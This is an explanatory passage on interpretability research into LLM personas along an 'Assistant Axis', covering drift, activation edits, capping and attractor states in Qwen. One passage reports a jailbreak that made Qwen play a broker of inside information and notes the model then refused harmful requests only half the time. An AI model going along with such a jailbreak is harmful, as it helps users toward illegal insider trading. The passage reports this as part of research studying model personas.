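The evidence for Aura comes from a conversation in which Qwen drifted along the Assistant Axis. Position on that axis alone can't identify a persona, as the angel and the demon show. Drift also doesn't show that the model resists leaving a region. In another conversation from Lu and colleagues, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information. Its activations gradually returned to the assistant's range as the user asked for ordinary explanations, and it then refused the next harmful request half the time. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the assistant attracts the model, but the more ordinary questions could also have caused the return.

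Beckmann and Butlin's own experiment is better evidence that a persona persists. As a model generates text, it stores information about earlier tokens for attention to use later. In a conversation where Qwen was behaving like Aura, they edited this stored information along the Assistant Axis, but only for the model's own past answers, and left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, while the edited model called itself a "language model" all ten times. The current persona therefore depends partly on stored traces of the earlier one. This makes a persona somewhat resistant to change, but that could also happen in a smooth space.

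They also found that the persona is not continuously active. When they capped activations only while Qwen was writing, its projections while reading the user's messages barely changed. While reading, the model seems to use the axis to represent the user. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a persona might still count as present then, because the model is ready to return to it.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) connects drift with the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. Repeated convergence would support the idea that preferred regions exist, but not that they have sharp boundaries. Researchers could test for boundaries by pushing a model's activations different distances from the assistant persona, then stopping the push and asking the same neutral questions each time. If the space has separate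 regions, the model should return to the assistant persona after small pushes and settle into another once a push passes some threshold. There should be no such threshold if the space is smooth.
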